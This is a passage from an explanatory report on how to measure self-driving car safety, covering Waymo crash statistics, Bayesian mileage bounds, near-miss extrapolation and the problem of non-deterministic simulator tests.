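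The data from all five areas are also inconclusive for some types of crash. Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment against 13 expected, and 19 secondary crashes, in which an earlier collision leads to another, against 30 expected. Neither difference is statistically significant. The difference is much clearer for pedestrians, with 7 injury crashes against 93 expected.

Deaths are the hardest outcome to draw conclusions about. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes alone, so it reports them only together with serious injuries. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024. It found no fatal crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. Human drivers in the same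 places were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, 50 million miles would bring an average of 1.1 fatal crashes, and a third of the time there would be none.

The same rate over 271.3 million miles gives about six fatal crashes. This figure is rough because Waymo's mix of cities has changed since 2024. If the fleet had been in one fatal crash, drivers at the human rate would have one or fewer over the same distance only 2% of the time. If it had been in three, they would have three or fewer 15% of the time. The conclusion therefore depends on one or two crashes and on whether they belong in the count.

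At least one such crash has happened. On 19 January 2025, a Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit a line of cars waiting at a red light in San Francisco. It killed someone in one car, which then bumped an empty Waymo in the same line. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes the collision as a poor reason to call Waymo dangerous. Few people would disagree, but the collision would count as a failure under the taxi service's definition, which ignores fault.

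Even with no fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, the bound would have been 1.1 per 100 million miles, just above the taxi service's own limit of 1.

Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways and combines all of the company's software releases. Waymo says that splitting the miles by release would make the comparisons less precise, which seems a reasonable defence when measuring the service's effect on road safety. But a safety case for the next release is about the safety of that release. Waymo had driven more than 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, and its fleet was adding about 17 million a month. A release that served for one month without a death would support an upper bound of only about 18 deaths per 100 million miles.

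### The dispute over the human benchmark

The mileage Waymo reports is undisputed, but estimates of how often human drivers crash on the same streets differ widely. For injury crashes, Teoh and colleagues' human rates can be compared with Waymo's benchmark in crash involvements per million miles.

| Area | Human rate, police reports | Same, with unreported crashes added | Waymo's human benchmark | Waymo's cars |
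|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 | 0.67 |

Waymo assumes that people do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and it raises its benchmark accordingly. Applying the same correction to the police figures explains nearly the whole difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still more than three times as high. The likely reason is that Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most and where people crash more often.

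Waymo's choice is fairer in principle, since a taxi downtown should not have to match the crash rate of a commuter in a quiet suburb. But it makes the result depend on a statistical model of where crashes happen. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark, but only 47% fewer than the uncorrected police figures. Waymo's cars do better in all four areas even against the uncorrected figures, which favour human drivers, so the evidence that they do better is stronger than the evidence for how much better.

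Readers can easily correct for unreported crashes twice. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026), which covered the figures when Waymo released them in September, suggested that the cars are probably even safer than the data show because people leave so many crashes unreported. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes already adjusts for the unreported ones. The argument is stronger for serious injuries and airbag deployments, where the benchmark has no such adjustment.

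Teoh and colleagues dealt with unreported crashes differently. They read the companies' crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They decided that only 22% of 736 crashes would have been reported, including 64 involving driverless Waymos. The resulting crash rate was 68% below the human one, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%, and there were 81% fewer injury crashes. The judgments are subjective, and many descriptions lacked detail. The sample was also too small to give precise rates for some groups. Three crashes with cyclists gave a rate 1.19 times the human one, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's later data, with 9 cyclist injury crashes against 65 expected, are much more informative about cyclists.

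Empty cars make the comparison harder to interpret. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be injured, but 31 of the 64 crashed Waymos were empty. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbag deployments, which happen whether or not anyone is inside, have fallen by about as much as injuries. Empty seats are therefore unlikely to explain most of the reduction, though they may explain some of it.

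Which driver to compare against is partly a question of values. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* asks whether beating that average is the right standard. Waymo also uses a stricter model of a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the road, but only to judge how its cars avoid collisions. Waymo cannot derive a crash rate from this model because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that condition.

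A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans instead compared Waymo with New York's ride-hail drivers, and concluded that Waymo's rate of crashes involving a death or serious injury was 1.5 times theirs. Miller rejects the finding and says the San Francisco red-light crash is a third of the evidence for it. If that means there were three crashes, the 95% interval around 1.5 runs from about 0.3 to 4.4, even if the rate for ride-hail drivers is exact, which is too wide to show which group is safer. The report also compares Waymo's driving in other cities with driving in New York.

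Outsiders can check these results only because Waymo publishes its mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other companies do not publish theirs, so no one can calculate their crash rates. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) likewise criticizes the lack of a common yardstick for the industry's safety claims. Even The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* acknowledges that some of the analyses have come only from Waymo's own researchers. The IIHS study provides some analysis from outside Waymo, but its results do not carry over to other companies' cars.

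### Adding what engineers knew beforehand

The zero-failure bound does not account for anything a developer did before driving. Two fleets with the same clean record get the same bound, even if only one has a thoroughly verified emergency braking system. Bayesian inference can account for this earlier work through a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, which is then updated with the driving record.

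Engineers can rarely justify a full prior distribution for the failure rate. They might be able to defend being 90% sure that the rate is below some figure, but not the rest of the distribution. With few or no failures in the record, the shape of the prior can determine the result. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) therefore uses only the claim they can defend and assumes the least favourable prior consistent with it.

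Zhao and colleagues' version needs four numbers:

- *p*, the limit in the claim;
- *ε*, a stricter engineering goal that the developers tried to reach;
- *θ*, their confidence before road testing that the system meets this goal;
- *p*ₗ, the lowest failure rate that is physically possible, given that tyres burst and engines fail.

Their theorem says that the least favourable prior puts all its probability on just two failure rates. It assigns a probability of *θ* to a rate between *p*ₗ and *ε*, and the remaining 1 − *θ* to a rate above *ε*. For a record without failures, it is easy to see where the two points must lie. Among the rates that meet the goal, *ε* itself is the one that makes a clean record least likely, so it earns the system the least credit. Among the rates that break the claim, the one just above *p* is the hardest to rule out, because it produces a clean record most often.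 After *n* miles without a failure, the confidence that the system meets the claim is at least:

**θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]**

In Zhao and colleagues' worked case, the claim is that the car matches the human rate of 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. The developers' goal is a rate a hundred times lower, and before the test driving they are 90% confident that they have met it. Their starting odds are therefore 9 to 1, and 95% confidence in the claim requires 19 to 1. After n miles without a fatality, the odds have grown by a factor of e^((p−ε)n), where p is the human rate per mile and ε is the goal. They reach 19 to 1 after 69 million miles. The zero-failure bound, which does not use the developers' prior confidence, requires 275 million, so including that confidence reduces the driving by three-quarters.

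A weak prior increases the mileage needed, to 476 million miles for developers who are only 10% confident that they have met the goal. The mileage equals the zero-failure bound when prior confidence is close to 50%. The same arithmetic applies to systems with less demanding safety targets, such as robots that inspect offshore rigs. If the limit is one failure per 1,000 miles, the goal is ten times stricter, and developers are 90% confident that they have met the goal, fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure are enough, compared with about 3,000 for the zero-failure bound.

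### How much the prior has to carry

The saving comes almost entirely from the developers' initial confidence, so a regulator who accepts the result is mostly accepting that confidence. In the worked case, 69 million miles of driving raise it from 90% to 95%. If the developers had started at 95%, they would have needed no driving.

Ninety per cent confidence in a rate of 1.09 fatalities per 10 billion miles is a strong claim to make in advance, since establishing it by driving alone would take about 21 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simulation or from verifying a relatively simple safety subsystem that does not use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. This is plausible for some hazards. A separate brake controller can be small enough to verify thoroughly, but it cannot brake for a person its sensors do not detect.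 Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, doubts that current safety monitors are good enough to justify such confidence.

Another weakness is that a single fatality makes the result depend on *p*ₗ, the lowest possible failure rate. In the worked case, the developers had little reason to think carefully about this number, because it makes no difference as long as nobody dies. After a fatality, the least favourable prior is one in which a car that met its goal was almost perfect, so a death would have been nearly impossible. The fatality is therefore strong evidence that the car did not meet its goal. With *p*ₗ at one per million billion miles, one fatality raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million under the classical calculation. If *p*ₗ were one per 100 billion miles, the distance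 would be about 710 million.

CBI is also conservative only about the part of the prior that the developers do not specify. If they are too optimistic about *θ*, that optimism carries over into the result. CBI cannot support a claim stricter than *ε*, however far the cars drive, and a claim only slightly looser than *ε* requires very long distances.

A software update affects both the prior and the miles. If the old miles no longer count, each release needs its own 69 million miles, or about four months of driving for a fleet that adds 17 million a month. If the team wants to keep the old miles, it has to quantify its confidence that the update did not make the system less safe. Suppose it has reached 95% confidence in release 6 and is 95% sure that release 7 is no worse. If the two judgments are independent, it can claim only about 90% confidence in release 7. Several updates in a row would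 soon cancel the confidence gained from driving.

Zhao and colleagues argue that if a stable safety subsystem determines the overall failure rate, the learned software can change while that rate stays roughly constant. They call this a first approximation, because new driving software may create new kinds of failure for the subsystem to catch. They also tried to forecast trends across updates, using 51 months of Waymo data on how often test drivers took over from the software. Such forecasts can help to plan a test programme, but they are poor evidence of safety because a company can reduce takeovers by telling its drivers to intervene less.

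### Miles driven in different conditions

Popov's main objection applies to both the zero-failure bound and CBI. Both are black-box methods that treat every mile as equally risky, whether the car drove it on a quiet motorway or in a crowded street in the rain. Their defenders can reply that the test miles only need to be typical of future miles, but Popov considers this a strong assumption that is hard to justify and harder to enforce.

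His alternative divides the ODD into operating conditions, each with an uncertain accident rate and an uncertain share of the driving. The overall accident rate is the average of these rates, weighted by share. Every mile then provides information about both how safely the car drives in that condition and how often it encounters the condition.

A record without failures can raise the expected failure rate if it shows that the system operates in riskier conditions more often than assumed. Suppose the taxi team expects 0.5 fatal collisions per 100 million miles by day and 5 by night, and assumes that 5% of the miles are driven at night. The overall rate is then 0.73, within the limit of 1. The taxis drive 10 million miles without a death, but 20% of those miles are at night. If the team treats all miles alike and uses a simple exponential prior, its expected rate falls to 0.68. If it treats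 day and night separately, both rates fall slightly, to 0.48 and 4.5, but the larger share of night driving raises the overall rate to 1.3, so the fleet no longer meets its claim.

Popov's examples are also invented, so they show that black-box methods can be too optimistic but not how often this happens. Zhao and colleagues accept that changing road conditions may violate their model, but regard the model as an acceptable approximation in many practical cases. Waymo's figures give some support to both sides. Its injury crash rate varies only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across the five areas, although its human benchmark varies from 1.95 to 6.71. But whole cities are broad categories, and an average for Phoenix could hide a large difference between dry afternoons and wet nights.

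If the miles are divided by condition, each condition needs enough data of its own. A fleet can collect that data much faster than any single car. In *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference* (2025), Popov proposes that all the cars pool their miles and accidents to estimate the accident rate in each condition. Each car then combines these shared rates with a record of where and when it drives. In the taxi example, a fleet that keeps night driving to 5% has an overall rate of 0.68, but a taxi that works only nights has a rate of 4.5, more than four times the limit. The operator could restrict that taxi without stopping the others.

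Popov looked for real data to test the method on, but the accident databases he examined in the United States, Britain and Germany did not record enough detail. The method also relies on each car recognising which condition it is in. A car that mistakes a wet night for a dry one applies the wrong rate. Popov does not analyse the effects of a car failing to detect that it has left its ODD, and leaves this for later work.

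### Extrapolating from near misses

Cars have many near misses for every collision, so safety researchers have long hoped to use near misses to estimate crash rates without waiting for crashes. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate hundred-year floods from a few decades of river levels, offers a way to do this. In 2006, Praprut Songchitruksa and Andrew Tarko applied it to right-angle collisions at intersections with traffic lights.

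Suppose the taxi service records every time a taxi passes within a metre of a pedestrian, and notes by how much the gap fell short of a metre. A shortfall of a full metre is a collision. The theory says that, for a wide range of processes, shortfalls beyond a sufficiently extreme threshold follow approximately the same family of curves:

**Probability that the shortfall exceeds y = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)**

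*σ* sets the typical size of the shortfall, and *ξ* sets how quickly shortfalls become rarer as they get larger. When *ξ* is zero, the expression becomes e^(−y/σ). The team fits both numbers to its recorded near misses, then calculates the probability at one metre.

If the taxis have 400 near misses per million miles, with *σ* at 10 centimetres and *ξ* at zero, about one near miss in 22,000 is a collision, or one collision per 55 million miles. This result is very sensitive to *ξ*. At 0.1, the taxis would have a collision every 2.6 million miles, and at −0.1 they would never have one. A million miles of data leave an uncertainty in *ξ* of about 0.1, even if the team knows *σ* exactly. After 100 million miles and 40,000 near misses, that uncertainty falls to about 0.01, which narrows the estimate to between one collision per 34 million miles and one per 94 million. The team would expect only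 about two collisions in that distance, and from a count of two alone, the highest plausible collision rate is 30 times the lowest.

This gain in precision depends on near misses and collisions belonging to the same process, but they may have different causes. Most of the taxis' near misses probably involve people whom the car saw and avoided a little late. If there were also a type of pedestrian that the detector never recognised, whom the taxis met once in 20 million miles and always hit, these collisions would nearly quadruple the rate but add no near misses to the data. The fitted curve would look just as good as before. In Kidd and Spivey's tests, the Honda never slowed for reflective strips, which suggests that such gaps are real.

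A taxi's own near misses may also fail to predict collisions caused by other road users. In Teoh and colleagues' study, 28 of the 64 driverless Waymos were standing still at the time of the crash, and 53 were not the striking vehicle. A record of how closely the taxis pass pedestrians is little help in predicting how often other drivers hit them from behind. The team would need separate near-miss data for that, such as how late the drivers behind brake.

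A team with a large fleet can test part of the method. It can fit the curve to one year's near misses, predict the number of minor collisions of the same type in the following year, and compare the prediction with the actual count. If the two disagree, the team should not extrapolate further. If they agree, the method has worked for collisions common enough to count, but the team still has to argue that fatal collisions arise in the same way.

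## Testing a system that behaves differently each time

The safety team can stage a dangerous situation on a track or in a simulator and repeat it as often as it likes, instead of waiting for its taxis to meet one. But a pass is weaker evidence than it would be for a crane hook, because the next run may end differently. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran one simulated scenario 20 times with the same version of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. A stationary vehicle blocked the Apollo car's way, and another car was waiting at a red light. In 16 runs the Apollo car drove round the obstacle and stopped well behind the waiting car. In the other four it pulled up alongside, turned left from a lane meant for going straight on, and hit the waiting car.

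A team that ran this scenario once would have had an 80% chance of recording a pass. To interpret such a result, the team has to find out what differed between the runs and whether that will also vary on the road.

### Where the variation comes from

Some of the variation is deliberate. A planner may generate random candidate paths and pick the best, and some learned controllers turn random numbers into movements. Computers produce these numbers from a starting value called a seed, so engineers can reproduce them by reusing the seed.

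Other variation comes from how computers do arithmetic. They round results, so the order of operations can matter. In standard double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 if the computer adds the first two numbers first, and 0.6 if it starts with the last two. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, point out that rounding alone is repeatable. Results vary when parallel processors finish their shares of a calculation in a different order each time.

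| Source of variation | How engineers can control it in a test | Does it occur on the road? |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices by the planner or controller | Fix and log the seed | Yes |
| Timing of threads and messages | Run the modules in a fixed order, or record their messages | Yes |
| Order of floating-point operations | Keep the hardware and program build the same, and force a fixed order | Yes |
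| Sensor noise | Fix its seed in simulation; on a track, they can only reduce it | Yes |
| Simulated traffic and weather | Fix and log the seed | Real traffic and weather vary, but in their own way |
| Simulator start-up, time step and processor load | Reset the simulator before each run, fix the time step, limit the load | No |

A vehicle can behave differently each time even if its main components do not. Huai and colleagues examined Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system, and found that each system's planning module always gives the same output for the same input. But in a moving car, the planning module works with the latest messages it has received from the other modules. If a message about a pedestrian arrives a few milliseconds late, the planner uses the pedestrian's previous position. On a real road, the light, the dirt on the lens and the sensor noise also change,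 so the whole vehicle never receives the same input twice.

Small differences can then grow. In a simulator that runs at 20 frames per second, a car travelling at 40 mph covers 0.9 metres between frames. If it detects a pedestrian one frame later, it starts braking 0.9 metres closer to them. From then on, its cameras record a slightly different scene, and other drivers may react differently.

### Measuring the test equipment first

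Chance and colleagues tested CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator built on a game engine, without running any driving software in it. They made cars and pedestrians follow fixed waypoints at a T-junction and repeated each of six tests 1,000 times, varying how much other work the computer had to do.

When only pedestrians moved, their paths were identical to within a trillionth of a metre. For cars that did not collide, the standard deviation of position reached as much as 7 cm. After a car hit a pedestrian, it reached 59 cm, and about five seconds later the position of a second car, not involved in the collision, also began to vary. When the researchers kept the processor load at or below 75% and ignored everything after a collision, the deviation stayed below 1 cm, their tolerance for urban tests.

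A team can reasonably end a run at the first collision if it only wants to know whether the car hits someone, but it won't see what the car does next. Huai and colleagues mention a 2023 crash in which a human driver hit a pedestrian, who then became trapped under a driverless Cruise car. To test this kind of event, a team needs a simulator that stays repeatable after an impact.

Rare deviations are also easy to miss. In earlier trials by Chance and colleagues, 997 of 1,000 runs matched almost perfectly, while three strayed by more than about 10 cm. At that rate, a batch of 100 runs has a 74% chance of containing no such deviation. Averaging all the runs would also have hidden the three, so the team recommends reporting the largest deviation and increasing the number of runs tenfold at a time until that deviation stays within the tolerance.

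Adding driving software makes the results less stable. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) cut the 25 routes of a standard CARLA benchmark into 128 scenarios. They ran each scenario ten times with TransFuser++, a neural network that turns camera and lidar data into driving commands. The recorded traffic violations changed between runs in 40 scenarios, or 31%. They attribute the differences to the simulator because they had frozen the network's parameters and controlled its randomness. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, they repeated the experiment with a newer version of CARLA and 220 other scenarios, and the violations changed between runs in 44% of them.

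In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) compared five combinations of simulator, driving software and test design. They ran each test ten times and checked up to four requirements, such as staying in lane and keeping a distance from other vehicles.

| Simulator and driving software | Scenarios | Share with changing results | Study |
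|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA 0.9.10.1, TransFuser++ | 128 | 31% | Osikowicz and colleagues |
| CARLA 0.9.15, TransFuser++ | 220 | 44% | Osikowicz and colleagues |
| MetaDrive, built-in neural network | 1,000 | 0.3% | Osikowicz and colleagues |
| CARLA, built-in controller | 1,000 | 4–16%, depending on the requirement | Amini and colleagues |
| CARLA, Pylot (several neural networks) | 1,000 | 0–6% | Amini and colleagues |
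| CARLA, Transfuser (one neural network) | 100 | 0–40% | Amini and colleagues |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, with traffic | 1,000 | 22–74% | Amini and colleagues |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, empty single-lane road | 1,000 | 1% | Amini and colleagues |

These percentages rest on different definitions of flakiness. Osikowicz and colleagues call a scenario flaky if the number of violations of any kind changes between runs, so a scenario in which the car hits one vehicle in some runs and two in others counts as flaky, although the car fails every time. Amini and colleagues' figures include only tests that switch between pass and fail on the same requirement, which they call hard flakiness. They call changes in a measured value, such as the distance to the nearest car, soft flakiness. The widely quoted finding that about a third of CARLA scenarios are flaky therefore does not mean that a third of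 them switch between pass and fail.

The two BeamNG rows use the same simulator and driver, so the much lower figure on an empty road suggests that the scenario matters at least as much as the software. A verdict can also be stable when the runs differ. In the newer CARLA study, the runs diverged in all 220 scenarios, usually within the first three observations, which suggests that the cause is how CARLA sets up a scenario. In 124 of those scenarios, however, all ten runs produced the same violations.

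### Deciding which variation to keep

Some researchers, such as Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2022) in *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*, discard flaky tests. To see what this would remove, Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests, with ten runs each. Only one test was physically impossible, because the streets disappeared from under the car. In 11 tests a vehicle became unstable, for instance by spinning on the spot. The other 28 showed ordinary variation, such as a car that hit another vehicle in some runs and missed it in others. Discarding these 28 would remove the scenarios a safety case needs most, in which a small difference decides whether the car crashes.

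Even so, the simulator's accidental variation is not necessarily a good model of the road. If cars stray further when the processor is busy, the measured failure rate may depend on what else was running on the server. The taxi team should remove as much of this variation as it can, then deliberately vary what changes in service, such as the pedestrian's starting position and the sensor noise, using distributions measured on the road and a logged seed for each run. The same applies to a random planner. Fixing its seed helps engineers study a failure, but a pass with one seed is evidence about only one of the paths the planner might choose.

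Some failures come from the way a particular simulator models cars or draws roads, and fixing the seed makes them repeatable but doesn't remove them. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) describe a 70-metre road with three bends on which the same lane-keeping software stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in two others. Their method, MultiSim, runs each candidate road in two simulators and directs the search towards roads on which the car does badly in both. They call a failure valid if it occurs in all three simulators in the study. On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 65% when the researchers searched in two simulators separately and merged the results, and 47% when they used only one.

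Agreement between simulators makes it less likely that a failure is a quirk of one program, though the simulators may all share the same error. Requiring agreement can also reject real failures that occur only sometimes. If a fault appears in half of the runs in each of three simulators, running each simulator once will show the fault in all three only one time in eight. The taxi team can use agreement to decide which failures to investigate first, but it should not count a scenario as passed because it failed in only one simulator.

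### Recording and replaying a failure

Engineers want to reproduce a failure to find its cause, but rerunning the scenario may take many attempts. DeFT, a tool by Huai and colleagues, records the messages that Apollo's modules exchange while the car drives. For each path the planner produced, DeFT looks for the position, route, traffic-light and prediction messages that the planner must have used. It rules out any message that appeared after the path, then runs the planner alone on the remaining candidates until the planner reproduces the path.

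Collision results changed between runs in 187 of 6,158 scenarios from eight test generators. DeFT's replays deterministically detected all 658 collision failures in the study and cut the time needed to reproduce failures by 44% to 78%.

A replay can confirm that the planner made a bad decision, but it cannot show that a repaired planner would have avoided the collision. Once the repaired planner chooses a different path, the recorded messages no longer match what the car's sensors would detect, so the team needs to run the whole system again to test the repair.

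Engineers also want to know which parts of a long scenario caused the failure. Delta debugging, a standard technique, removes part of the test and runs the rest. If the test still fails, the removed part was unnecessary. It repeats this until removing any single remaining element makes the failure disappear. Delta debugging assumes that one run is enough to show whether the failure remains, but a flaky failure does not appear in every run. Suppose a taxi fails in 30% of runs, and the engineers remove an irrelevant cyclist. A single run will pass 70% of the time, and they will wrongly conclude that the cyclist mattered. They need nine runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

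Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, adapted the technique by running each shortened test repeatedly and comparing its failures statistically with the original ones. This takes a lot of computing time, so their faster versions accept a promising cut provisionally, check it thoroughly later, and undo it if it fails the check. They tried the technique on three systems with different sources of randomness:

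- a lift dispatcher that uses random search to assign lifts to passengers, in a deterministic simulator;
- a small wheeled robot whose simulator, messages and processing times vary;
- a robot arm whose neural network turns random noise into movements.

The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. Valle and colleagues explain that the removed parts had added random effects that sometimes prevented the failure. A shortened test is therefore better for debugging, but engineers should not expect the same failure rate in service, where the cyclist and everything else are still present. The search also favours versions that happened to fail often during the search, so engineers should measure the final version's failure rate with new runs.

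### Estimating the failure rate

Once the team has removed the variation caused by its equipment, it can estimate the failure rate from the remaining runs. If a taxi fails a scenario 5% of the time, the chance that *n* independent runs all pass is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 59 runs.

| Runs, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a car with a 5% failure rate would have failed at least once |
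|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 40% |
| 20 | 14% | 64% |
| 59 | 5% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | Over 99.9% |

Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking a simulator for flakiness with at least 30 scenarios and ten runs of each, which takes about 25 hours if a run lasts five minutes. This is a sensible first check, but ten runs would miss 60% of the scenarios that fail one time in twenty. The shares of flaky scenarios in their own studies, also based on ten runs, are therefore probably too low.

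Failures leave a wide margin of uncertainty too. Apollo's four collisions in 20 runs are consistent with a true collision rate from 6% to 44%. If its developers changed the software and then recorded 20 passes, that would be fairly good evidence of an improvement. Had the change made no difference, there would be about a 5% chance of all four failures falling in the first 20 of the 40 runs. But the new failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

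The team should decide before it starts how many runs to make, and count all of them. Software developers often rerun a flaky test and accept it if it passes. If the taxi team allowed three attempts and accepted any pass, a car that failed 20% of runs would pass the test 99.2% of the time.

The opposite mistake is to treat a test that failed once in ten runs as one that always fails. Amini and colleagues tested Pylot with random tests. When they ran each test once, the car came too close to another vehicle in 19 tests. When they ran each test ten times, it did so in at least one run of 66 tests. The extra runs help find weaknesses, but they do not make Pylot more dangerous. A safety claim needs the share of runs that failed, because the taxi gets only one attempt at each encounter.

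Running every test many times can be impractical, so Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run which tests are flaky. The classifiers' F1 scores, which are lowered by both missed flaky tests and false alarms, were 82% to 96%. A team could use such a classifier to decide which tests to rerun, but flaky tests that it wrongly labels as stable would get no extra runs.

### Why repeats cannot replace new scenarios

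Twenty passes with a person in dark clothes under a street lamp give little evidence of how the system would handle a person in reflective strips. If the team combines many scenarios into one failure rate, it has to allow for the similarity between runs of the same scenario. Statisticians measure this similarity with the within-scenario correlation *ρ*, which is 0 when runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different ones, and 1 when every scenario either always passes or always fails. For example, *ρ* would be 0.5 if 18% of the scenarios each failed in 55% of their runs and the others never failed.

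With *N* runs in total and *m* runs of each scenario, the results carry about as much information as this number of independent runs:

**Effective runs = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]**

For 1,000 runs and a correlation of 0.5, the result depends heavily on how the team divides them up.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Effective runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 667 |
| 200 | 5 | 333 |
| 100 | 10 | 182 |
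| 50 | 20 | 95 |

If all 1,000 runs passed and the team treated them as independent, it would report an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. With 50 scenarios and only 95 effective runs, the bound is about 3%, ten times higher. This calculation is approximate. The team also cannot estimate the correlation from runs that all passed, so it has to estimate it from earlier tests or assume a cautious value.

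Repeating the same scenarios more times barely helps. At a correlation of 0.5, even unlimited runs of 50 scenarios give only as much information as 100 independent runs. The taxi service's limit of one impact per 500 people lying in the lane requires 1,500 independent runs without an impact, so the team would need at least 750 different scenarios. The team also has to draw the scenarios in proportion to how often they occur in service, or weight the results accordingly.

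Repeating runs makes more sense when a new scenario is expensive to set up. If setting up a scenario costs *C* and each run costs *c*, the most precise estimate for a fixed budget comes from about √[(C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ] runs per scenario. If moving the mannequins and lights on a test track costs as much as nine runs and the correlation ρ is 0.5, the team should run each scenario three times. In a simulator, where a new scenario may cost almost nothing, the team should usually run each one once. It can then investigate failures and near-failures by repeating those scenarios.

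### The rule that decides pass or fail

All these calculations assume that someone can tell a pass from a failure. The rule for doing so is called the test oracle. For a calculator it is the correct answer, but when a taxi meets someone lying in the lane, stopping, slowing down and changing lanes may all be acceptable. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) argue in *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the algorithm judging these responses therefore becomes safety-critical itself.

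A faulty test oracle can make consistent behaviour look random. In the flakiest scenario of the 2025 CARLA study, a software bug made the car drive through a street barrier in every run, but CARLA reported anything from zero to five collisions. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect a fault in its collision sensor, which could report the same impact several times. A team looking only at the collision counts would have searched for a random fault in the driving.

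If an oracle wrongly reports an impact in 1 run in 100, even a perfect taxi will appear to exceed the limit of 1 in 500. The engineers will probably discover this error, because they investigate failures. But if the oracle misses impacts, those runs enter the safety case as passes, and the engineers may never look at them again. The team should review a random sample of passes, and stage some collisions to check that the oracle reports them.

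A pass or fail verdict also leaves out useful information. Twenty runs in which the taxi stays at least 1.5 metres from the person are more reassuring than twenty in which the gap varies between 2 centimetres and 3 metres, although both sets contain only passes. As well as the verdict, the team should record the smallest gap in each run and the impact speed in any collision. They could then also see whether an update has made near misses more common before one becomes a collision.

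A car can also pass a test for the wrong reason. Koopman, Kane and Black describe a planner that avoids a pedestrian only because it randomly chose a path around them. Suppose the taxi does not detect the person, but two of its three equally likely paths avoid them. It would pass a single run 67% of the time and three runs in a row 30% of the time. Its chance of passing 20 in a row is about 1 in 3,300, so 20 runs would almost certainly expose this kind of luck.

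Repeating a test does not expose a lucky pass if the cause of the luck is part of the scenario. If the taxi brakes for a shadow next to the mannequin, it will brake every time. The team can test for this by removing the mannequin and leaving the shadow. If the taxi still brakes, the earlier passes were not evidence that it detects people. The team can also vary details from run to run, so that developers cannot tune the software to one fixed test. But as Koopman, Kane and Black note, changing the positions of the vehicles probably does not show whether the detector has learned to recognise only particular test objects. The team has to change the mannequin and its clothes as well to check that.

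### Whether safety functions should have to be deterministic

Engineers could avoid much of this work if every safety function had to give the same output for the same input. A railway signalling engineer argued for this in a comment on the article by Koopman, Kane and Black, comparing making non-deterministic behaviour safe to making Russian roulette safe without removing the bullet. The engineer wrote that "complexity is the enemy of safety" and argued that non-deterministic algorithms are a poor way to improve safety because they make a system much harder to analyse and test.

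The argument for determinism is strongest for small functions. Suppose an emergency brake controller takes only distance, speed and road grip as inputs, with 100 possible values for each. If it is deterministic and keeps no memory of earlier inputs, a computer can test all one million combinations, and one test of each is enough. If it makes random choices, the team would need about 3,000 passes for each combination to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, or 3 billion runs in total. Investigators can also reproduce what a deterministic controller did in an accident, provided the car recorded its inputs.

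One argument against a general requirement for determinism is that a car on the road never receives the same input twice. Koopman, Kane and Black point out that a detector may find a pedestrian in one image and miss the same pedestrian in another that looks identical to a human. Such a detector can be deterministic and still be as unpredictable in practice as a random one. Nobody can test every possible camera image. A deterministic function can also fail every time, as when the Honda never slowed down for a mannequin in reflective strips.

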